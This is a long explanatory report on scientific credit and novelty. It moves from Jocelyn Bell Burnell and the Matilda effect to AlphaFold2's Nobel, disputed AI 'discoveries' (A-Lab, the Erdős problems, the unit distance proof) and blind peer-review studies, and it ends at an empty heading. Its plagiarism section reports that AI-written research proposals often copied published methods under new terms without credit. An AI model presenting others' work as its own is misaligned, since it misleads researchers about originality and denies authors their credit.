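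The Academy's own reasons remain secret. The Nobel Foundation keeps nominations and deliberations closed for at least 50 years, which for the 1974 prize ended in 2024. But its *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences* normally keep material about a named person's research closed during that person's lifetime. A candidate also needs a written nomination, so it is possible that nobody nominated her.

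In 2018 she received a special Breakthrough Prize worth $3 million, which she gave away to support physics students from under-represented groups. Cherwell's *Jocelyn Bell Burnell* notes that the prize had previously gone to Stephen Hawking and to the teams behind the Higgs boson and gravitational waves. The University of Oxford's *Jocelyn Bell Burnell* still describes the discovery as work recognised by a Nobel Prize "to her supervisor".

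### Invisible technicians and the Matilda effect

In his 1989 essay "The Invisible Technician", the historian Steven Shapin asked why assistants are so hard to find in the records of early science. His main case was the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle, who paid many people to work his air pump, take readings and write up notes, but seldom named them in print. He was most likely to mention them when something broke. One exception was Denis Papin. Boyle acknowledged that Papin ran many of the experiments in one book and wrote much of the text, but the book was still credited to Boyle.

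Shapin explained this by distinguishing skill from authority. An assistant might be the only person in the room who could make the pump work, but he was a paid servant, and readers would not take a servant's word for a new fact about nature. They trusted Boyle because he was a gentleman with a reputation to lose, so he vouched for the results and got the credit for them. This explains how scientists can accept a piece of work and withhold credit from those who did it, since the person whose word makes a result believable need not be the person who produced it.

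Bell Burnell's argument about responsibility is a modern version of Boyle's position, with the supervisor in place of the gentleman. Her name was on the paper, which made her much more visible than Boyle's assistants, but she did not receive the recognition that usually follows such credit.

Another explanation is that she was a woman. In 1993 the historian Margaret Rossiter coined the term "Matilda effect" for the tendency to overlook women's scientific work or credit it to men. She meant it as a companion to the Matthew effect, and named it after Matilda Joslyn Gage, a nineteenth-century American campaigner who had written about the neglect of women inventors. One of Rossiter's cases was Lise Meitner, who helped explain nuclear fission but did not share Otto Hahn's Nobel Prize for discovering it. Merton's use of Zuckerman's interviews also fits the pattern, and he later said she should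 have been a co-author.

Collected cases show that this happens but not how often, and they are hard to apply to a single decision made in private. Journalists certainly treated Bell Burnell differently. They asked how many boyfriends she had and whether she was taller than Princess Margaret, and photographers had her run down a bank waving her arms. The comparison with Hulse is some evidence that her sex affected the Nobel decision, because he was a male student and did win. But his prize came 19 years after Hewish's, and the Academy may have learned from the complaints. Bell Burnell was both junior and female in 1974, and the public evidence isn't enough to separate the effects of the two.

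### What AlphaFold2 predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Christian Anfinsen shared the 1972 chemistry prize for finding that the order of the amino acids basically fixes the shape. In principle, then, someone who knew the order could work out the shape.

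In practice this was extremely hard. A chain of 100 amino acids has around 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), in which the Nobel committee for chemistry explained its choice. Finding the shape by experiment is slow. Biologists had identified more than 200 million protein sequences, but the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held only about 200,000 experimentally determined structures.

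AlphaFold2 starts by lining up a protein's amino acid sequence with those of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. One part of the program keeps two tables, one of the related sequences and one of the distances between pairs of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to improve the other. A second part represents each amino acid as a small triangle in space, and shifts and rotates the triangles until they form the protein. The program then feeds the result back to the beginning and repeats the process several times. Its designers chose this arrangement, but AlphaFold2 learned the rules for turning sequences into shapes from examples in the Protein Data Bank.

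### The blind test

Researchers in this field had an unusually good way to test one another's claims. In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Experimenters have worked out these shapes, or soon will, but have not released them, so nobody can fit a prediction to the answer.

The assessors lay each predicted shape over the real one. They count the percentage of amino acids that lie within a certain distance of the right place, repeat this for several distances and take the average. With the usual distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the score is

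GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström, and so on. Suppose that a protein has 100 amino acids, and a prediction puts 70 of them within 1 ångström, 90 within 2, 96 within 4 and all 100 within 8. It scores 89. A single badly misplaced loop costs only a few points, whereas it could ruin a score based on the average error.

On the hardest proteins, the best scores stayed below 40 through 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised the best score to about 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached about 90 in 2020. The Academy treats a score of about 90 as equal to experimental accuracy, because experiments also have errors. In *Nature* in 2021, Jumper and his colleagues reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold2 and 2.8 for the next best method. The group of David Baker, who would share the 2024 prize, came second in the contest's overall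 ranking.

### How laboratories came to rely on it

The contest persuaded specialists almost at once. Andrei Lupas, a biologist assessing the entries, also tested AlphaFold2's model against X-ray data from a protein whose structure he had spent about ten years trying to work out. The data could have contradicted the model but did not, and with the model as a starting point, his group solved the structure in half an hour.

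DeepMind made AlphaFold2's code public in 2021. It also released databases of predicted structures, first for human proteins and later for most of the 200 million known sequences. Baker's group quickly built a similar program. Joan Conaway, the president of the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB), said in the society's *Nobel for breakthrough in biochemistry* that structure prediction had "enormously accelerated" research on proteins. By October 2024 more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold2, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024). That figure doesn't measure how often the program was right, but AlphaFold2 gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, which helps laboratories decide what to check.

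Heiner Linke, who chairs the Nobel chemistry committee, explained its view at a meeting of laureates in the summer of 2026. He said that AlphaFold deserved a prize because DeepMind had published it for others to inspect and reproduce, trained it on public data curated by scientists, and produced predictions that people could verify (Mihai, 2026, *AI Is Changing Science*). These reasons all concern whether others can check the work, and none requires anyone to understand how the program gets its answers. The committee's own paper could offer only a "probable explanation", that AlphaFold2 had learned which arrangements of atoms are physically stable. Mathematicians had more difficulty accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem because they had no independent experiment to compare it with.

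Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, define scientific discovery as producing new explanatory understanding. They count a correct prediction without insight as a technical achievement that may not be a discovery. The Academy still called AlphaFold2's work a discovery in its press release. It could have called the work an improvement instead, because Alfred Nobel's will offers the chemistry prize for a "discovery or improvement", and AlphaFold2 was clearly a major improvement.

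### Why Hassabis and Jumper won

The Academy gave half the 2024 prize to Baker "for computational protein design" and the other half jointly to Hassabis and Jumper "for protein structure prediction". Baker worked in the opposite direction from structure prediction, starting with a shape and looking for a sequence that would fold into it. In 2003 his group made a protein unlike any found in nature.

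The press release consistently attributes the work to people. Hassabis and Jumper "developed an AI model to solve a 50-year-old problem", and "with its help" they could predict the structure of nearly every known protein. In its longer paper, the committee calls the program an "ingenious piece of neural network engineering" by Jumper, Hassabis and their co-workers, but in the same sentence it describes AlphaFold2 as "the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence". This could mean a breakthrough in the field of AI or one made by an AI system, and the committee did not say which.

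Those co-workers are the most obvious omission. The 2021 paper listed 19 of its 34 authors, including both laureates, as equal contributors. Jumper led the project and Hassabis founded and ran the company, so they were natural choices if the Academy had to pick two, but a reader could not have identified them from the author list alone.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences acknowledged that the progress "would not have been possible, of course" without the structural biologists who filled the Protein Data Bank. Some of their 200,000 structures had already won Nobel Prizes, as the Academy pointed out, but most had not. Channing and Ghosh argue that hiring and promotion committees undervalue such data, even though a good dataset may remain useful for decades after newer models replace the one it trained. They also give the founders of CASP much of the credit for the breakthrough, because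 the contest turned a vague ambition into a problem on which progress could be scored.

The limit of three winners explains some of this. Baker, Hassabis and Jumper filled all the places, whereas one was left empty in 1974. The limit cannot explain everything, because the statutes also let each awarding body decide whether its prize may go to an institution, so the Academy could in principle have honoured the AlphaFold team or the Protein Data Bank as a whole. The Nobel Foundation's table of prizes up to 2023 lists organisations only as winners of the Peace Prize, so a science prize for a team would have broken with custom.

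### Instrument or discoverer

One way to defend the 2024 decision is to call AlphaFold2 an instrument. On this view its builders made the discovery, just as astronomers, not telescopes, make discoveries. The Nobel record supports this, since Ryle won his share of the 1974 prize largely for a way of combining radio telescopes. Jumper similarly sees AI as a tool that scientists can question and test. Omar Yaghi, a 2025 chemistry laureate, told Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, that the creators of future systems would "ultimately get the credit".

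But people who build an instrument do not usually get the credit for everything found with it. Hewish designed the telescope, and critics complained in 1974 that this should not have been enough to earn him the prize. The instrument view is therefore a better argument for a prize for the prediction method, which is what the citation names, than for crediting DeepMind with whatever a biologist later learns from one of the 200 million structures.

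AlphaFold2 also did more of the work than a telescope does. Bell Burnell's telescope drew lines on paper, and she had to recognise that some of them were strange. AlphaFold2 found patterns that its builders could not have written down, and the committee wrote of the "knowledge" the program had acquired, though it put the word in quotation marks. Still, people chose the problem, prepared the examples and decided what would count as success. Bell Burnell's main contribution was noticing something outside the plan, and AlphaFold2 could not have noticed that something other than a protein structure was interesting.

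According to Chemistry World's *Did AI just win the Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry?*, many people commented online that the 2024 prizes recognised artificial intelligence and not the laureates' own achievements. The physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for early work on machine learning. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told Reuters that the winners had earned their recognition, but that the lack of a Nobel Prize for mathematics or computing had skewed the result.

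Channing and Ghosh argue that headlines of the form "AI scientist discovers X" hide the people who curate data, run experiments and maintain equipment, much as stories about lone geniuses hid assistants and technicians. They compare this with the neglect of Rosalind Franklin's part in finding the structure of DNA, and think that crediting the machine makes the old problem worse.

They are right that the headline "AI solves protein folding" leaves out everyone from the crystallographers to Jumper. Changing it to "Hassabis and Jumper solve protein folding" would credit those two but still leave out nearly everyone else, as did many accounts of discoveries made long before there were computers. Crediting the others would require a longer list or a description of who did what, and neither fits easily in a headline or on a medal.

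### Could a machine win?

Alfred Nobel left his science prizes to "the person who shall have made" the most important discovery. The Nobel Foundation's statutes, in a copy from January 2025, also allow prizes for institutions and for works by two or three people. They exclude people who have died and do not mention AI. A program is not a legal person, and *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (Cristianini, 2024) lists this among the obstacles to an AI winning a Nobel Prize. The clause on institutions might cover the company that owns a program, but not the program itself.

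The Nobel organisation has since described AI more boldly without changing who can win. The Nobel Foundation's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) describes a new strategy that stresses the opportunities digital technology offers for "systematising and discovering new knowledge". The programme for the Foundation's *Nobel Prize Dialogue*, a public meeting in Seoul in September 2026, went further, stating that AI "has moved beyond being a mere tool for scientific research". Two of that year's medicine laureates, Karl Deisseroth and Georg Nagel, were more cautious when they arrived in Stockholm in December. In Geo News' *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026), both recommended using AI as a tool, and Nagel added that people have to check whether its answers are true.

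The Academy could probably interpret its rules to allow a prize for a machine if it wanted to, since it already reads "the preceding year" in Nobel's will to include much older work. Someone else would still have to nominate the machine in writing, because the statutes do not allow candidates to apply for themselves.

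## AI results whose novelty was disputed

Scientists could easily tell that AlphaFold2's predictions were new, because nobody had determined the shapes of most of the proteins. It was much harder to tell in other cases, where AI systems reported compounds, mechanisms and proofs that looked new, and specialists then found some of them in older publications.

### The A-Lab's compounds

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to make and test powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of the 58 it tried. The targets were crystals that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. Programs trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed the powders and heated them.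 If a recipe failed, another program suggested a new one.

The hardest step was identifying what came out of the furnace. The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal reflects X-rays strongly at angles that depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms, producing a characteristic pattern of peaks. Nobody had made the target compound before, so the team had no measured pattern for it and simulated one from its predicted structure. One program compared the simulated pattern with the powder's measured pattern. Another adjusted the simulation to fit the measurement and estimated how much of the powder was the target. The team counted a run as a success if the target made up more than half the powder.

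Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned the identifications within days. Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues re-analysed each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Some of the automated fits were poor, but the most common problem was disorder. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas similar elements in real crystals often share positions at random. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two-thirds of the products were probably known disordered materials.

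For example, one of the targets, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, contains the same elements in the same proportions as a mixture of three parts ZnCr₂O₄ and one part ZnFe₂O₄, two old compounds that mix easily. A crystal with chromium and iron in separate, fixed positions would differ from this mixture and add some peaks to the X-ray pattern, but they would be very faint because chromium and iron scatter X-rays almost equally.

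Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues formally replied in 2026 with *Author Correction*, after re-analysing the patterns by hand. They removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ from their list of successes because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. They confirmed 36 of the other 40 successes and found four inconclusive. They also said that readers had misinterpreted their claims of novelty, and that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

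That is a large concession, because the paper's original title ended with "novel materials", which most chemists would have taken to mean new to science. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) still cites the paper under that title. Leaving a compound out of the training data is a sensible test of whether a program can handle something unfamiliar, but it does not show that the compound is unknown to chemists. The A-Lab team defended its identifications better, since independent reviewers checked the new analysis, although Leeman and colleagues had rejected many of the same identifications. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) now treats the A-Lab as evidence that a machine can run a synthesis campaign, and adopts the narrower claim about novelty.

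The novelty of crystals designed by MatterGen, a Microsoft program, has also been disputed. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a paper by Juelsholt whose title states that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset".

### An unpublished answer in microbiology

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a set of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had tested it on a question his group had already answered in unpublished work. This should have been a good test of originality, because the system could not have copied the answer from a paper.

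The question was about phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which use phages to spread. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but no tails, so it needs a phage's tail to get into another cell. Most phages infect only a narrow range of bacteria, yet biologists had found the same cf-PICIs in quite different species.

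Penadés's group had discovered that cf-PICI heads can leave a cell without tails and then join tails from other phages. If one of those phages infects a different species, its tail lets the cf-PICI enter that species too. The co-scientist produced five hypotheses in two days and ranked this mechanism first. Penadés told the BBC that his group had spent years on the problem and that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not. A similar suspicion, about private user data, came up in the 2026 dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof.

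But the system had a good deal to work from. The title of a 2023 paper by Penadés's group already stated that these elements steal phage tails to spread. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the co-scientist had been working with this paper. The group assumed at the time of writing that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage in the same cell. The new step was to drop that assumption. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, "but in different bits".

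This weakens the claim of originality but does not eliminate it. The step from the 2023 paper was short, and Penadés had made it easier by choosing a question he knew had an answer. But his own group knew that paper better than anyone and had still taken a long time to abandon its assumption. The system may have had an advantage because it gave the assumption less weight. It is also hard to judge from one success how often the system's top-ranked hypothesis is right.

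The co-scientist also did no experiments. By Koertge's standard, Penadés's group discovered that cf-PICIs spread in this way, because they had good evidence for it, and the co-scientist produced a correct guess. Such a guess could still help a group that had not yet done the work. Penadés said that his group had begun to investigate another of the five hypotheses, one they had not thought of before.

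### Ten "unsolved" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems in his papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website and marking each as open or solved. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been searching by hand for forgotten solutions when he asked ChatGPT, which found one. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more problems.

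Sellke described the problems online as "listed as open", but in October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

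Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had scraped answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Sawhney and Sellke had used it to search the literature, and it was Weil who presented the results as new. The search was useful. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke list the ten solutions and point out that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems others had already solved.

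Weil's mistake was easy to make because "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. Two months later Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price made the same mistake more innocently. They used GPT-5.2 to solve problem 333, and on Christmas morning Barreto announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that within hours another user pointed to a solution in a 1977 paper by Erdős. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

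### How many solutions were new

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind, made a more systematic attempt in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran an AI agent on all 700 problems that Bloom then listed as open. A built-in checker narrowed the answers to 212. Human graders could judge 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the correct answers relied on a misreading or a badly worded problem, often one that made the solution trivial. The other 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

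Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left four that seemed new. The team had once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they and other experts found earlier solutions. None was removed from the count because of a mathematical error. A later survey, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), gives the number as five, probably from an earlier version of the paper.

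The earlier solutions were in places few people would look. One was a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently did not realise they had solved an Erdős problem. Another problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for a mathematics Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues found that tracing such sources, which formal verification cannot help with, took longer than checking the proofs.

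Barreto and Price succeeded with problem 728 in January 2026. The problem is about when certain whole numbers divide others. Its wording was vague, so users of the site had to work out what Erdős meant. GPT-5.2 found a solution, and Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, verified it in Lean. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a user known for finding earlier solutions looked for one to this problem and found none. The mathematician Terence Tao agreed that the AI systems had worked more or less autonomously, but added that people had found similar results proved by similar methods. Barreto himself stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

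Tao also started a public wiki to record what AI had contributed to each Erdős problem. *From Solvers to Research* counted the wiki's entries as of 30 June 2026, when updates stopped.

| Contribution of AI | Problems |
|---|---|
| Little human help, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| Little human help, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| Little human help, building on earlier work known beforehand | 37 |
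| Significant work by both people and AI | 116 |
| Finding earlier work | 77 |

The wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified results, and one problem can appear in several rows, so these figures are not totals of solved problems. They also cannot give a success rate, because nobody recorded how many attempts failed. The wiki is useful because it separates questions that Weil's post conflated. It can also be corrected later, by moving an entry from the first row to the second when somebody finds an old paper.

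### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a result that was harder to dismiss. One of its unreleased models had disproved a geometry conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface.

A square grid is a good start. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point inside the grid has four others at distance 1. But a large grid also has many pairs at distance 5, because 5² = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². From any point well inside the grid, one can go five steps along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other, and reach 12 points at that distance. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1, so each such point now has 12 partners and not four. Erdős improved on this by choosing distances whose squares are the sum of two squares in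 many ways. For some constant *c* > 0, his grids have at least

*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs. The extra part of the exponent, *c*/log log *n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this must happen for every arrangement of points, and most experts believed him.

The AI model found ever larger sets of points with at least *n*^(1 + ε) unit distances, where *n* is the number of points and ε is a fixed number above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof with an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. An ε this small would make no visible difference to any arrangement a person could draw, but any fixed value above zero disproves the conjecture.

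The construction generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point represents a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more prime numbers to find distances that many pairs of points share. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of larger number systems, each with more building blocks than 1 and *i*.

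Most of the ideas in the proof already existed. Mathematicians had known since the 1960s how to build suitable sequences of number systems, and others had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Another part of the argument resembles a method by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The new idea was to let the number systems grow without limit in this problem. Will Sawin, who helped check the proof, explained why people might have missed it. Replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one of the right kind gives essentially the same result, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample and given up, warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

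Mathematicians disagreed somewhat about how original the AI proof was. Arul Shankar thought the model had shown "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the right group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI proof, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them. Timothy Gowers wrote that he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

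Gowers also suggested a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose an expert needs a hint that takes *k* yes-or-no answers to specify, and then time *t* to finish the proof. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^*k* possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one answer, though here it counts as more than one because hardly anyone expected a counterexample to exist. Gowers guessed that the other hints were fairly short. The measure is informal, but under it a result can be new even when all its parts are old, which makes it a better test than asking whether each part has appeared before.

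Within weeks of the proof, mathematicians had substantially improved the result. Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of numbers. By August 2026, Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of real significance, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

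Epoch AI, a research group, also made future claims easier to judge. It asked Bloom to choose 68 important problems that were still open that month. Earlier training data should not contain a solution to any of them, unless Bloom and everyone else had overlooked one. Such an oversight is much less likely for problems that specialists have studied for decades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 in the standard test and three more with extra attempts.

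### Looking for plagiarism

Novelty is harder to judge in research proposals than in mathematics, where researchers can compare exact statements, because two proposals can describe the same method in different words. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language processing to look for the unacknowledged sources of 50 documents written by AI. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents and took the other 14 from examples published in earlier studies.

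The experts scored each document from 1 for completely original to 5 for a direct copy of a method from one or two papers. A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to confirm them. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24 per cent of the documents. Including cases where the authors could not be reached raises the total to 18, or 36 per cent. The experts gave only two documents a score of 1.

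One proposal, called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", followed a 2023 paper step by step but changed the terms. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The proposal came from a study by Si and colleagues, in which experts rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. Those experts judged novelty from what they knew, while Gupta and Pruthi's experts searched for earlier work the proposals might have copied, which probably explains much of the difference in their judgements.

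Software was little help in detecting copied research. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When they gave a language model both the proposal and the original, it recognised the copying about 89 per cent of the time. When the model had to find the original with a search tool, the rate fell to between 51 and 69 per cent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals they tested it on. Finding the original was harder than recognising the match, as it had been for DeepMind's mathematicians.

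Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, which may have encouraged high scores, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. But a busy expert can easily miss a source, so the true rate of plagiarism could be higher. The experts also covered only one field, and the 36 new proposals were written by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study is good evidence that AI systems sometimes repackage published methods. Its most important limit is that the experts examined no proposals written by people, so it cannot show that AI systems do this more often than people do.

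### Human rediscovery

People also rediscover things, and they usually lose priority but keep their reputation. If a mathematician proves a theorem and someone later finds it in an old journal, colleagues normally assume that the mathematician had not read it. Wood pointed out that this assumption is harder to make for a language model. Mathematicians have to cite earlier work that influenced them, so readers take a missing citation as a sign that they worked independently. But ChatGPT is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work", and its paper on unit distances left out closely related ideas.

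Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the risk that a model reproduces something from its training without attribution. They searched their agent's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had taken its four rediscovered solutions directly from the literature, but they could not rule out an indirect influence. A model may be unable to reproduce the argument of a paper in its training data. It may also have learned the argument from a textbook or a later paper that doesn't name the source. Even a complete list of the training data would therefore not show whether the model had worked something out for itself.

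The same problem arises with human scientists. Correns may have forgotten reading Mendel's paper, and historians can't check his memory, just as mathematicians can't trace an idea through a language model. The problem is much greater with a language model, though, because it may have trained on far more papers than Correns could have read in a lifetime.

Feng and colleagues say that in their experience human results are very rarely redundant in this way. They suggest that the AI solutions were so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them. That is plausible, but people also check AI claims unusually hard. When a company announces that a machine has solved a decades-old problem, dozens of readers look for an earlier solution, which they seldom do for an ordinary paper by a person. In a fairer comparison, the same experts would search for sources for a mix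 of human and AI results without knowing which were which.

The same standard of priority should apply to people and AI. Whether a compound is new to science doesn't depend on who made it, and problem 333 had been solved in 1977 whether or not GPT-5.2 had seen the paper. For originality, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence when a result comes from a language model, such as the model's training cutoff, its logs and a serious literature search. The people who publish the result should do that search, because they are the ones claiming novelty. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) notes that universities use such claims to judge what a researcher is likely to do next, as well as the work itself. A person who independently rediscovers a theorem has shown an ability that may lead to a new one. A model that does so may have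 the same ability or may have recalled the proof from its training data, and the finished proof often looks the same in either case.

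## Papers and ideas produced by AI in peer review

Journals and conferences usually ask other researchers to judge a paper before accepting it, a process called peer review. If reviewers give a low mark to a paper by an AI system, they may be biased against AI, or the paper may be weak. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing only what reviewers know about the paper's source. The clearest experiment of this kind involved two human authors.

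### A famous author and an unknown one

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested the Matthew effect with a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, and his work had about 54,000 citations. Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42 citations. Both worked at Chapman University, so a difference between institutions could not affect the result. Nobody had posted or presented the paper, and reviewers could not find its authors by searching online.

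A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison the invitation named no author, so a name could not affect who agreed to review it. Those who accepted then received the paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

| Name on the paper | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
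| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

The name also changed how reviewers answered more specific questions. They rated Smith's version above the anonymous one, and Inoua's below it, on whether the information was new, whether the data supported the conclusions and even whether the figures and tables were appropriate. A good reputation is some evidence of good work, but these reviewers had the whole paper in front of them, so they had less reason to rely on reputation than an editor with no time to read it.

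This experiment is much better evidence for the Matthew effect than the citations of Lewontin and Hubby's pair of papers, because only the name shown to reviewers differed. But it tested only one paper in one field. Nearly half the reviewers who saw no name wanted to reject the paper, and a name may matter less when a paper is clearly excellent or bad.

In another part of the experiment, the invitation named the author. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review when the author was Smith and 28.5 per cent when it was Inoua. Those who knowingly agreed to review Inoua's paper judged it less harshly than those who saw his name only after accepting. The same could happen with AI, since people who volunteer to review a machine's work are probably more sympathetic to it than most scientists.

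### Blind comparisons of research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is an early large comparison of human and AI research ideas. Forty-nine researchers in language processing each had ten days to write a proposal. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, wrote competing proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide its source. In a small test of the rewritten proposals, experts could tell human from AI only half the time, no better than guessing.

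Reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The overall scores were closer, at 4.85 for AI and 4.68 for people, and that difference could easily be due to chance. These proposals were among those that Gupta and Pruthi later searched for plagiarism.

The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43 per cent of those they had worked on. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and used one group's scores to predict which ideas the other would rank high or low, the predictions were right 56 per cent of the time.

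The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas worked. It randomly assigned human or AI ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and then wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores below are again out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
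|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the human lead significant on most measures, but reviews of the same project are not fully independent. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas than that the human ideas were better.

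The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because running an experiment does not change whether somebody has published the idea before. The second group of reviewers spent longer on each review and had a finished method to examine, which may have helped them recognise familiar techniques. The first reviewers misjudged the ideas even though they did not know a machine had produced them, so hiding the source does not ensure an accurate judgement.

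### A workshop paper by the AI Scientist

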